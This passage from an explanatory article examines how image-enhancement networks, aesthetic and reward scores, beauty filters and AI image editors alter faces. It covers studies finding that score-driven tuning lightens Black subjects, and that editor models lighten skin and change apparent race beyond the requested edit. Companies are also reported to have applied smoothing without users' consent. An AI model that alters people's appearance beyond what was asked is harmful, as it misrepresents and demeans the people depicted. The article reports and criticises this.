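|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average squared error | 59.2 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
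| Smallest average absolute error | 62 | 0 | 14 |
| Majority vote on pairs | 62 | 0 | 14 |
| Smallest worst case | 55 | 7 | 7 |

In the vote, raters see two versions at a time and pick the one closer to their taste. The version at 62 beats every alternative by 80 to 20, so the minority's votes don't change the result. Engineers often use squared error because it is easy to optimize, and I suspect few of them think of it as deciding whose preferred skin tone the model adopts.

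Averaging can also change the lightness of people's skin when nobody disagrees about taste. A network trained this way predicts the average target for all the inputs it can't tell apart. Suppose a face has a lightness of 45 in the unedited picture. Among similar training pictures, 80% show light-skinned people in shade, whom the retoucher raised to 62, and 20% show darker-skinned people in good light, whom the same retoucher set to 48. Unless something else in the picture reveals the lighting, the network gives both groups 59.2, which makes the darker-skinned people 11.2 units lighter than the retoucher wanted. Unlike a real difference in taste, this error can be fixed with better training pictures.

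Skin texture blurs in a similar way. If a noisy picture doesn't show clearly which of two neighbouring pixels contains a pore, the guess with the smallest squared error is a faint smudge across both. Across a whole cheek, these smudges look like skin smoothing.

The developer is unlikely to notice any of these choices, and no one has to knowingly choose between the two groups. During training, the developer mainly sees the average loss. In the lightness example, it falls from 39.2 to 31.4 as the output moves from 62 to 59.2, which looks like progress. Many datasets also store only a single target or an average rating for each picture, so the data doesn't show the 20% as a separate group even before training starts. The user sees one finished portrait, with no version at 48 to compare it with.

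### Scores instead of examples

Retouching thousands of photographs takes weeks, but people can rate each one in seconds. An aesthetic scoring model learns from such ratings to predict how much people will like a picture. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, made by a nonprofit that publishes open training data, is probably the most influential of these models. Schuhmann (2022) writes in *LAION-Aesthetics* that it predicts how much people would say they like an image, from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by the predictor. The predictor is still in use, and NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter* offers it as a ready-made component for choosing training images.

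Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced whose ratings the predictor learned from. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, with around 210 votes per picture. The rest were rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, who scored generated images, and 18 LAION volunteers. Most of those pictures had a single rating. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone and said he chose the mix of datasets by his "subjective taste".

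Contest voters also judged how good a photograph was for a theme, not just how good it looked, and pictures in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The original contest data recorded how much voters disagreed, and the most divisive pictures tended to be unconventional. But the predictor was trained only on average scores, so an innovative picture that half the voters loved could have the same score as a dull one that nobody minded.

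To see which kinds of images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of about 1.2 billion images with those of the roughly 625,000 that scored 6.5 or more. Captions mentioning women were more common in the high-scoring group than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Captions mentioning Asian or African communities were more likely to be in that group than those mentioning Caucasian or European ones, so the predictor showed no simple preference for white people. However, captions often don't mention that somebody is white.

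Captions are indirect evidence, because pictures captioned "woman" may include more professional portraits, in which case the predictor could be scoring the photography rather than the subject. The team's test on paintings is more direct evidence of a preference. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic French street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of 762 Picassos.

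### Steering a generator with a score

Newer scoring models, known as reward models, often learn from comparisons between generated pictures. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers picture A to picture B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

In the lightness example, 80% prefer 62 to 48, so the score gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The minority still counts for something here, because without it the gap would be larger. It matters much less once a developer tunes a generator to produce high-scoring pictures. In a common form of preference tuning, the odds of producing A instead of B are multiplied by

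e^((s_A − s_B)/β)

where β sets how closely the generator must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer a smooth-skinned version of a face to a textured one, and that the generator used to make both equally often. The score gap is only 0.2, but with β at 0.1 the tuned generator makes the smooth version 88% of the time. A slight lean among the raters has become close to a rule.

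In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested how images change when software adjusts them to raise each of several scores. They used neutral prompts, such as a photo of a doctor, and chose random starting noise that produced a person of a particular perceived race. They then adjusted the noise to raise the score, without changing the generator. The table gives the share of pictures initially showing Black people that a classifier labelled White afterwards.

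| Score being raised | Black subjects labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 86% |
| ImageReward | 81% |
| CLIP | 33% |
| Baseline that only adds fine detail | 10% |
| PickScore | 8% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 6% |

HPS and ImageReward learned from people's rankings of generated pictures, mostly for overall quality and match to the prompt. The instructions did not ask raters which race they preferred, yet both models ranked White people highest in sets of closely matched pictures, even when the prompt described a bad trait such as dishonesty. PickScore also learned from human choices but did no worse than the baseline, so training on preferences doesn't always cause this problem.

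The experiment used small, fast generators to make images of imaginary people, and software assigned the race labels. It therefore doesn't show that a phone or an editing app would do the same to a real photograph, but it does show that a score accepted as a measure of quality can reward something nobody intended.

Preference tuning may also help explain why raters found generated faces more attractive than photographed ones in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026).

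### Why generated skin looks waxy

In July 2025 Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released FLUX.1 Krea, a model designed to avoid the "AI look". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes that look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur.

*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarizes Krea's account, which blames the way developers choose and tune models. It says developers concentrated on measurable abilities, such as rendering text and counting objects, and judged beauty with scoring models, including LAION's, that favour female portraits, soft focus and high brightness. Many of these scoring models also work from low-resolution versions of pictures. Pores are barely visible at that size, so a generator probably loses few points by leaving them out.

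Krea also complained that pooling the preferences of people with different tastes leads to soft textures and bland compromises. The vote in the lightness example produced no compromise because there was a clear majority. A compromise can win when there is no majority. If 40% of raters like rough skin texture, 40% like a high gloss and 20% like something in between, the in-between version beats either extreme by 60 to 40, although it is the first choice of only a fifth of the raters.

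Krea's remedy was to tune the model towards a deliberate style. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the distributor's announcement, says the model outperformed earlier open models in human preference tests. If so, it lost little general approval by giving up on pooled taste. Krea's explanation is a developer's diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, and Krea has a commercial interest in it because it sells distinctive style. Still, the explanation fits what the scoring models are known to reward.

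A year later, Krea (2026) made the same complaint about the field, writing that most image models tend towards something "polished, safe, and nice". In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that filtering by aesthetic score introduces hidden biases, such as treating deliberate motion blur as a defect. They used such scores only to discard extremely poor images. Their training also included a preference-tuning stage, so somebody's taste still shaped the result.

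### Is majority taste fair enough?

A company that sells a camera to millions of people has to choose some default, and what most customers like is easier to defend than what one engineer likes. In the lightness example, the majority's choice also gives the smallest average distance from what people wanted, 2.8 units against 4.5 for the squared-error compromise. FiveK gives this argument some support, because if trained retouchers typically differ by only 3.3 units, then on most pictures the majority's choice is close to what the minority wanted.

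But few of these systems measured what a majority of their users prefer. FiveK's usual target is one student's edits, which did well with one group of viewers, and LAION's predictor depends heavily on contest photographers and AI enthusiasts. Goree, Khoo and Crandall write that most early work on scoring tried to estimate a group's average rating, while some recent work adapts to individual raters from a few examples. They connect the newer approach to the argument from feminist aesthetics that objective standards for subjective pleasures tend to be biased. An average can accurately describe the people who were asked, but a developer who calls it "quality" or "ground truth" treats other tastes as errors.

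A company could fix the sampling by surveying its actual customers, but skin would still be a harder case than sunsets. Suppose a camera has ten unrelated settings, and customers split 80–20 on each. The average person is outvoted on two of them, and only about one person in ten million is outvoted on all ten, which seems fair enough. With skin lightness, the same 20% may be outvoted in every portrait.

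A vote also doesn't measure how much each side would mind. In the example, the developer could move the default from 62 to 59.7 without most of the majority noticing, since the change is no larger than the 2.3-unit threshold. The default would still be 11.7 units from what the minority wanted, so the concession is small, but a simple vote would never produce it.

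## How are faces smoothed and reshaped, and when was it done without asking?

A beauty filter smooths or recolours a face, or moves its features, to bring it closer to a standard of attractiveness. Most of the techniques are much simpler than the networks in the previous section, and inexpensive phones could run them ten years ago.

### Finding the face

The software first uses a detector to draw a box around the face. A second model then places landmarks, which are numbered points on features such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the jawline. One common research scheme has 68 points, and newer ones have several hundred. A given number always marks the same feature, so one set of instructions works on every face.

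The software uses the landmarks to build a skin mask. It takes the area inside the face's outline, cuts out the eyes, eyebrows and lips, and often drops pixels whose colour doesn't look like skin. Somebody has to decide which colours look like skin. The mask stores a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so the effect fades out at the edges.

### Smoothing and the tolerance for blemishes

An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This removes pores, but it also smears the eyelids and the jaw. Edge-preserving smoothing avoids the smearing by averaging only pixels that already look similar. The standard textbook example is the bilateral filter, which calculates the new brightness B of a pixel p from the old brightness I of its neighbours q:

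B(p) = Σ w(p,q) I(q) / Σ w(p,q)

w(p,q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σ_r²)

The first part of the weight w shrinks with distance, and the second shrinks with the difference in brightness. The range sigma, σ_r, sets how quickly the second part shrinks.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 brightness levels out of 255. If a freckle is 8 levels darker than the cheek, neighbouring skin pixels keep exp(−64/200), or 73%, of their weight when they are averaged into it, so the freckle blurs away. Across an edge of 60 levels, such as the border of a dark eyebrow, the weight is exp(−18), or about 15 in a billion, so the edge stays sharp.

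The table shows how much contrast different marks keep after one pass of the filter. It assumes that each mark covers a tenth of the area being averaged, and it ignores the distance weights.

| Mark, and its original contrast with the skin | Tolerance 5 | Tolerance 10 | Tolerance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint freckle, 8 levels | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dark freckle, 20 levels | 19.9 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Mole, 30 levels | 30.0 | 27.2 | 6.6 |
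| Eyelash, 60 levels | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 |

The tolerance therefore determines what counts as a blemish. At 5, the filter mostly removes faint marks, and at 20 it removes most of a mole. The formula can't distinguish a pimple that will be gone in a week from a freckle someone has had since childhood, because it only uses brightness and distance.

The same tolerance also smooths faces more when they come out darker in the picture. A freckle that reflects 15% less light than the skin around it is about 9 levels darker on a face at level 118, but only about 4 levels darker on a face at level 44. (Both face levels come from the wall example.) With a tolerance of 5, the filter leaves about 30% of the freckle's contrast on the brighter face and about 5% on the darker one.

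Products usually blend the smoothed picture with the original:

output = I + k·m·(B − I)

Here m is the skin mask and k is the strength, which a "beauty level" slider might control. At half strength and a tolerance of 10, about 4 of the faint freckle's 8 levels remain. Whitening is simpler, since the software only raises the brightness inside the same mask. Phone makers rarely publish their formulas, and many probably use faster variants of the bilateral filter, but any filter of this type needs a threshold to separate the texture it removes from the edges it keeps.

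### Moving features and redrawing them

To reshape a face, the software moves the landmarks and stretches the picture to fit. For every pixel of the new picture, it works out which point of the old picture belongs there and copies that point's colour. To enlarge an eye, for example, it can fill a pixel at distance r from the centre of the eye with the colour found at distance

s = r × (1 − k(1 − r/R))

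where R is the radius of the affected area and k is the strength. With R at 30 pixels and k at 0.2, an iris with a radius of 6 pixels grows to about 7.1. At the rim, s equals R, so no seam shows. The skin around the eye gets squeezed to make room.

Slimming a jaw works similarly. The software divides the face into triangles with landmarks at their corners, moves the jaw landmarks inwards and stretches each triangle to fit. The background next to the jaw stretches too, so a door frame there may bend. If a hand covers half the face, the software may lose track of the landmarks, and the real jaw reappears.

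Generative filters use a neural network to replace the face with a new one. The best-known example is Bold Glamour, which TikTok released in February 2023. It thins noses, sculpts chins, raises cheeks and brightens eyes, according to OPB's *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023). TikTok said little about how it works, but experts told OPB that it uses machine learning to reshape the face into something new. Videos with the filter had more than 400 million views within about a month.

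Smoothing averages what the camera recorded, and warping moves it around, but a generative filter can add a cheekbone or an eyelash that was never there. It has no tolerance setting that an outsider could look up, and like the enhancement models, it gets its standard of beauty from its training examples. Users had to choose Bold Glamour, so they knew it was on. In the cases that follow, many people did not know that anything was changing their faces.

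### Selfie modes that lightened skin

Refinery29 (2015) reported that Samsung's Galaxy Ace 4 came with a filter called Beauty Face switched on by default in the front camera. The phone retouched selfies immediately after the user took them. Owners could turn the filter off, but many couldn't work out how.

In 2016 Mel Wells, a blogger and author, took her first selfie on a new Samsung Galaxy and saw that her freckles were gone. She wrote on Instagram that the default was "Beauty level 8". HuffPost UK's *Samsung's 'Beauty' Filter Is Reportedly Automatically Airbrushing Your Selfies* includes Samsung's reply that the default was level 2, and that customers love the setting and can switch it off. Samsung disputed the number but confirmed Wells's main complaint, that the filter was on by default. Digiday's *Instagram influencer slams Samsung for default airbrushing lens* reports that the filter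 also whitened her skin.

Huawei was more open about lightening and labelled one of its sliders "Whiten". RNZ's *When your phone tells you beauty = whiteness* (2016) pointed out that users could whiten their skin but not darken it, and enlarge their eyes but not shrink them. LG, Sony and Samsung had lightening features too, under less blunt names. When RNZ asked Huawei about the sliders, a spokesperson said the company was unable to comment on that area.

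Business Insider's *How popular smartphones make your skin look 'whiter' in selfies* (2017) contains the most careful test from this period. Shona Ghosh, a reporter who describes herself as dark-skinned, had noticed that beauty mode on her Huawei P9 made her look paler. She took selfies in an office with plenty of daylight and, because white balance differs between phones, compared each phone's beauty selfie with a normal one from the same phone. The Huawei P9 and P10 and the Samsung Galaxy S7 Edge could all whiten her skin, and the Samsung could also thin her face and enlarge her eyes. The iPhone 7 and Google's Pixel XL had no adjustable beauty settings for selfies.

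Ghosh set the Huawei sliders to their maximum, so her pictures show the direction of the change better than its usual size. She also didn't report that the modes were on by default. Samsung's statement to HuffPost UK is better evidence on that point, but the question remains open for Huawei. Even so, the two companies together sold about a third of the world's smartphones at the time, so an option they both offered reached many people.

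Neither company seems to have regarded the lightening as a mistake. On a support page for an older camera, Samsung says that Beauty Face brightens the subject's skin tone "to hide facial imperfections". This makes some technical sense, because skin close to white has less room for contrast, so marks on it fade. But the bilateral filter hides marks without making anyone paler, so the lightening was a separate choice. Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in 2020, has a support page titled *Photos taken by the phone are distorted, deformed, white skin, or unnatural*. There, Honor attributes these problems to its beauty and portrait modes and describes skin whitening as "one of the fashion trends in the industry".

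### The iPhone XS

Apple's iPhone XS had no beauty mode, but soon after its release in September 2018 owners complained that its selfies looked airbrushed. PetaPixel's *‘Beautygate’* (2018) collected their posts, including side-by-side comparisons of unfiltered selfies from the new phone and another phone. Unbox Therapy, a popular YouTube channel, called the effect "beautygate" in a video. Business Insider reported that Apple at first declined to comment. Abdul Dremali, an astrophotographer whose comparison went viral, said Apple told him it was working on a fix.

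Apple later told The Verge that the cause was a bug in Smart HDR, which merges several frames taken at different exposures. Like Google's HDR+, Smart HDR uses one frame as the base for the merged picture. That frame should have a short shutter time, which freezes motion and preserves detail, but the software sometimes chose the wrong frame for selfies, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Admits iPhone ‘Beautygate’ is a Camera Bug* (2018). MacRumors' *iOS 12.1 Addresses Two Major iPhone XS/XR Issues* (2018) describes the result as excessive blur and noise reduction. Apple fixed the bug in October 2018 with a software update that made the phone choose a sharper base frame.

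Apple's explanation is convincing. MacRumors' *Apple Planning to Fix 'BeautyGate' Skin-Smoothing Camera Effect in iOS 12.1 Update* (2018) explains that the noise reduction smoothed the entire image, not just the skin. A plaster wall would therefore have lost texture along with a cheek, as one would expect from a filter that only corrects noise. If Apple's explanation is right, the update should also have made pictures noisier, because a shorter exposure collects less light. AppleInsider's *How Apple addressed the 'beautygate' effect in iOS 12.1* found some extra noise in pictures taken after the update.

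It is still a little surprising that the phone shipped this way, since Apple's testers presumably took many selfies. They may not have noticed. But they would probably have found it easier to catch a bug that deepened everyone's wrinkles, because an unflattering error is easier to recognize as an error.

### TikTok's unrequested face change

In 2021 TikTok changed the shape of some users' faces even when no filter was on. One user, Tori Dawn, noticed that their jaw looked wrong when they recorded videos in the app, and that it returned to its normal shape when they covered most of their face with a hand. Inverse's *TikTok was altering people's faces without asking* recounts this from reporting by MIT Technology Review. A warp based on facial landmarks would behave this way if the software lost track of the face, but TikTok never confirmed the mechanism.

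Other users posted their own versions of Dawn's test. Dazed reported in June 2021 that some saw no change when they passed a hand over their face, while others found that the app had altered them too. Some also said their skin looked different. KnowTechie described the effect as an apparent test and reported that it seemed to be limited to Android phones and that users had no setting to turn it off. An effect that reached only some phones would fit either a test or a bug.

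MIT Technology Review asked TikTok about the effect, which seemed to stop two days later. TikTok acknowledged an issue but didn't explain the cause, so it isn't known how many people were affected, how long the change lasted or whether anyone at TikTok meant to release it. The speed of the fix suggests that the company could easily control the effect.

In May 2023, a TikTok user named Palermino made a similar complaint, saying the app was retouching her face automatically. She sells beauty products and says she never uses filters in her videos. She managed to remove the filters from her default settings, according to PetaPixel's *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App’s Camera* (2023). This is one person's account, and TikTok did not respond to the outlet that first reported it.

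Amy Niu, who was studying the effects of beauty filters for a doctorate, told MIT Technology Review that in China, WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, both include them in the camera by default. The University of Wisconsin's *TikTok Added Beauty Filters to Videos Without Telling Users* summarizes her remarks. A default that most users know about is less silent than the change to Dawn's jaw, but a person in someone else's picture may not know about it.

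### YouTube's processing of Shorts

Around June 2025, viewers began to notice that some YouTube Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos, looked as if AI had edited them. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) reports that faces and hair appeared too clean and neat to be real. Android Authority cites a Reddit user who called the Shorts "smeary", as if they had an oil-paint effect, and likened the changes to phone beauty filters.

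Two musicians with large channels brought these complaints into the news. Rick Beato thought a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked as though it had been filtered, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. His friend Rhett Shull compared the Instagram and YouTube copies of one of his own videos. In a video of 15 August, Shull pointed out differences in his guitar's pickup, the logo and wrinkles on his shirt, and the details of his hair. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* adds that skin in the altered videos seemed too smooth and ears seemed to change shape as the videos played.

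Five days later Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison to creators, wrote that the company was running an experiment on selected Shorts. Ritchie said it used "traditional machine learning" to unblur, denoise and improve clarity, without generative AI or upscaling to a higher resolution, and compared it with "what a modern smartphone does when you record a video". A Google spokesperson gave The Atlantic much the same account for *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025).

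The Atlantic was sceptical, noting that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition and that some upscalers use the same process as AI image generators. Such an upscaler could produce the plastic look, but that doesn't show that YouTube used one. Whether the processing counts as generative AI also makes little difference to the people in the videos, because denoising can erase pores even without generative AI, as the bilateral filter does.

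Ritchie's comparison with phones is partly fair, because phones also process faces without their owners' permission. But a phone's owner sees the finished picture before deciding whether to share it, while YouTube changed videos after their creators had approved and published them. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that phone owners can decide whether to turn on certain features, whereas YouTube was altering people's work and distributing it without their consent. Woolley somewhat overstates phone owners' control, since they can't turn off much of the image processing.

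Some creators had put the supposed defects in their videos on purpose. An artist known as Mr. Bravo runs videos through an old video recorder to give them a grainy 1980s look, and he told Reddit users that YouTube's processing had obscured it. A model trained to remove noise cannot distinguish grain added deliberately from unwanted noise.

On 26 August 2025 Ritchie promised an opt-out, and YouTube now has one. YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* says the company may automatically adjust a video's brightness, colour, clarity, sharpness or resolution. Channel owners can prevent this for future uploads by unticking "Let YouTube enhance visual quality" in the advanced settings, which they can do only on a computer. This is probably the opt-out Ritchie promised, although the page covers uploads in general and doesn't mention Shorts. Manual do Usuário's *How to disable AI “improvements”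 in YouTube videos* tells owners to untick the box, which suggests that it is ticked by default.

In October 2025, two months after Ritchie wrote "no upscaling" about the Shorts experiment, YouTube announced automatic upscaling for videos uploaded below 1080p. The company called the feature "AI-powered" in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*, and it is on by default, according to TweakTown's *YouTube confirms it uses AI upscaling on videos, enabled by default*. This time YouTube announced the change, kept the original files, labelled the upscaled version "super resolution" and let viewers switch back to the original resolution.

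The box on the help page doesn't affect videos that are already on the site, even though YouTube promoted higher resolution as a benefit for a creator's "entire back catalog" in *The latest news we announced in October*. Viewers can turn off super resolution, but the help page describes no such switch for changes to brightness, colour or sharpness. Only the channel's owner can prevent YouTube from sharpening a face in a video, and only in advance.

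### Finding out by comparison

People discovered all of these changes by comparing two versions of a face. Wells knew her own freckles, Ghosh could turn beauty mode off, and iPhone owners had another phone. Dawn used a hand to block the software, and Shull had a copy on Instagram. People have no such comparison for most photographs, especially when they appear in a stranger's picture and never see the camera's settings.

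The known cases are probably a biased sample. A filter that fails when a hand passes in front of the face, or that ruins a guitar logo, is easier to notice than one that removes a third of everyone's freckles on every phone of one model. If several companies adopted similar smoothing at about the same time, even people who switched phones would see little difference. Having only four famous cases doesn't mean that unrequested smoothing is rare or that companies usually get caught.

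The companies described the changes differently. Samsung called its filter an option that customers love, Apple called the smoothing a bug, TikTok acknowledged an issue, and YouTube called its processing an experiment and compared it to what phones do anyway. These descriptions may all be true, but a person whose skin has lost its texture in a picture looks the same whether the cause was a bug or a business decision.

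The companies' descriptions seem to go with different remedies. Apple and TikTok treated the change as a fault and removed it for everyone. Samsung and YouTube treated it as an improvement, so they defended it and pointed to a way to turn it off, though YouTube's didn't exist until after the complaints. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the remedy depends more on how a company views the change than on how much a face has changed. Nobody published measurements of the faces in any of these cases, so outsiders can't say whether Apple's accident smoothed skin more than Samsung's level 2 did.

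### Smoothing defaults in 2026

It is hard to find out which phones ship with skin smoothing on in 2026. Google decided in 2020 to leave face retouching off by default on its phones. Samsung's statement about level 2 is ten years old, and its current phones may well differ. Roepel (2026), in *Your Samsung Galaxy Phone Can Make Your Photos Look More Natural*, recommends Camera Assistant, an optional Samsung app, to owners who want more natural pictures. This suggests that some people find the standard processing too heavy, but it doesn't establish that the phones smooth skin.

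Honor's support page lists ten levels of beauty effect but doesn't give the default level for a new phone. If lowering the level doesn't help, Honor advises owners to restore the camera's default settings. This is weak evidence that the defaults don't whiten faces, because companies recommend a reset for almost every problem.

Owners can check their own phones with a version of Ghosh's test. They restore the camera's default settings, take a selfie, then set every beauty control to zero and take another in the same light. If freckles appear only in the second picture, the phone probably came with smoothing on. The test can't detect smoothing that no setting controls, such as extra noise reduction on areas the software identifies as skin, because it would affect both selfies.

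## Whose appearance is changed most?

Comparing a selfie taken with beauty mode to one taken without it can show how a phone changes one person's face. To find out whether software changes some people's faces more than others', researchers need to make the same comparison for many faces. They also need to measure skin colour numerically, which is difficult.

### Measuring skin colour

The two best-known skin scales sort skin into categories. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his six types in the 1970s to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. People of type 1, for example, always burn and never tan. Researchers who test image software adopted the scale anyway, but it represents dark skin poorly, as Balestrio (2026) points out in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. The newer Monk scale has ten categories based on how skin looks, and it covers the world's range of skin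 tones better.

Adding skin-tone categories can make it harder for people to agree on labels. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, had six people label photographs and kept a label only if at least four of them agreed. When they tried the Monk scale and an even finer one, they agreed on fewer than 30% of the pictures, so Lu went back to six categories. Fitzpatrick types run only from light to dark, so software could make someone's skin much redder without changing its type. This is one reason Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose measuring hue as well.

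Researchers can avoid human labels by calculating from the pixels. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness L*, its position between green and red (a*) and its position between blue and yellow (b*). The simplest measure of colour difference is the distance between two colours:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

This gives the size of a change but not its direction, so lightening a cheek by 10 units and darkening it by 10 units score the same. The individual typology angle does show direction, because it rises as skin gets lighter:

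angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

The table shows the usual cut-offs, with the matching lightness for skin whose b* is 18.

| Label | Angle | L* when b* is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° | above 75.7 |
| Light | 41° to 55° | 65.6 to 75.7 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | 59.6 to 65.6 |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | 53.2 to 59.6 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | 39.6 to 53.2 |
| Dark | below −30° | below 39.6 |

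Suppose a cheek has a b* of 18 and a lightness of 45. Its angle is arctan(−5/18), or about −15.5°, which is labelled brown. If software raises the lightness to 55, the angle becomes +15.5° and the label changes to tan. The colour difference is 10, more than four times the smallest difference viewers can notice.

The bands differ in width, which affects how many labels change. At this b*, brown covers almost 14 units of lightness and tan only about 6. Software that lightened everybody by 7 units would move every tan person into a new category, while about half of the brown people would keep their label. White balance can change a label too. If the software leaves the lightness at 55 but warms the picture until b* reaches 30, the angle drops to 9.5° and the person is classified as brown again.

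Lighting confounds all of these measures, because the light a camera records from skin depends on the lamp as well as the skin. Going from a lightness of 45 to 55 takes about 1.6 times as much light, or two-thirds of a stop, which someone can get by turning towards a window. The extra light would also raise b* to about 21, but the label would still change to tan. Balestrio cites controlled experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

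Lu calls the colour in the picture the apparent skin tone and the person's own colour the true skin tone. In Lu's 7,299 pictures, which have deliberately varied lighting, labels calculated from the typology angle matched the human labels 24.84% of the time. Random guessing among six categories would match about 17% of the time. Five AI models that can interpret pictures matched 40% to 49% of the time, but they tended to label middle tones as lighter. About three-quarters of the pictures show generated people, who have no true skin tone, so these figures measure only agreement with the human labellers.

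Comparing a picture before and after processing avoids much of the lighting problem, since both versions come from the same scene. The comparison works less well if the software can also change the lighting.

### Image editor models

An image editor model is a generative model that changes an existing picture to follow a written instruction. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what else these models change when someone asks for a particular edit. They used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labeled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups.

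The team wrote 20 instructions, none of which mentioned race or skin colour. Ten gave the person an occupation, such as senior executive, cleaner or athlete, and ten suggested a vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or relying on free meals. The team ran every instruction on every portrait with FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, three open-weight editors (models that anyone can download). This produced 5,040 edited portraits.

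Two commercial AI models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared each output with its original and scored the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 for no change. By these scores, the editors lightened skin in 62% to 71% of outputs, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Black and Indian people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

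The judges also scored whether the person's apparent race had changed. Such changes were less common, but the gap was wider, at 14% for Indian portraits and 1% for White ones. In one example, an editor was asked to edit a portrait of a Black woman in her thirties to show her as an executive. It made the requested edit but also lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed the texture of her hair. A user mainly checking the business clothes could easily miss these other changes.

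An editor can produce a gap like this without treating any group differently. Under a rule like Zeng's, the people furthest from the target colour change most. If an editor moves every face 30% of the way towards a lightness of 65, a face at 62 shifts by 0.9 units, too little to notice, while a face at 35 shifts by 9. This can't be the whole explanation, because such a rule would darken the palest faces, and the judges saw lightening in 44% of White portraits. Seo and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

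There is some evidence about where such a target might lie. Balestrio had two commercial image generators make 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", and more than 96% showed people who looked white. But those generators invented people from scratch, and Seo and colleagues tested different models.

### How much lightening was there?

The figure of 62% to 71% is probably too high. The instructions asked for new settings and roles, and a face under operating-theatre lights may reasonably look paler than the same face in a plain portrait. Seo and colleagues relied on judgments of skin tone instead of measuring the pixels, and recommend colour measurements for future work.

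Their scoring method also leans towards reporting lighter skin. When the two AI judges differed by one point, the team averaged their scores and rounded halves up. A split between "no change" and "slightly lighter" therefore became "slightly lighter", while a split between "no change" and "slightly darker" became "no change". The judges' instructions also included each person's race, which may have influenced their scores.

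Human raters saw much less lightening than the AI judges did. The team recruited 30 people online, and three of them scored each picture in a sample of 500. The humans' average scores for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI judges gave the same pictures 3.46 to 3.64. The humans' averages were about a third as far from 3, the score for "no change".

But the human scores confirmed that skin-tone changes differed by race, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. The evidence that the editors lighten some groups more than others is therefore stronger than any estimate of how often they do it. Still, the test included only 12 portraits of each race, so a few unusual ones could affect a group's result. Pale skin also has less room to get lighter, and the test left out the most popular commercial editors.

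The editors may have made people look younger as well. FLUX.2-dev had an average age score of 2.89, where 3 again means no change, but two of the 20 instructions asked for signs of ageing. If outputs for those two averaged 4.5, the other 18 must have averaged

(20 × 2.89 − 2 × 4.5) / 18 ≈ 2.71

That would be a slight shift towards youth, although the 4.5 is only a guess.

A smaller experiment on gender is less convincing. When instructions mentioned occupations, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit produced the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time. But many of the instructions contained a pronoun that matched the stereotype, such as "he" in a sentence about a lawyer, so an editor that only followed the pronoun would have produced the same result.

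### Describing the person first

Seo and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. For 500 of the edits, they had an AI model describe the person's skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features. They then put this description before the original instruction and reran the edit. One description began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions avoided racial labels in case those prompted stereotypes.

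The team reports detailed results for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's apparent race most. With the remedy, its race-change scores, which run from 1 to 5, fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These can't be averages over all the portraits. The average score before the remedy was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62 before reaching the minimum of 1. Yet the reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups, which were almost equal in size. Perhaps the team calculated them only for portraits that had visibly changed, or perhaps there is a mistake.

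The direction of the effect, at least, is plausible, because a model given a description of someone's skin has less to fill in. Skin-tone scores also fell, by 0.72 points for Black portraits and 0.03 for White ones. But the descriptions lowered the success score for the requested edit by 0.43 points on average.

The remedy also requires the most effort from the people for whom the editors perform worst. A Black user may have to describe their own skin, nose and hair before typing "make me look like a politician", a prompt that usually keeps a White user's face the same without any description. Seo and colleagues argue that editors should preserve these features unless the user asks to change them.

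### Filters people choose

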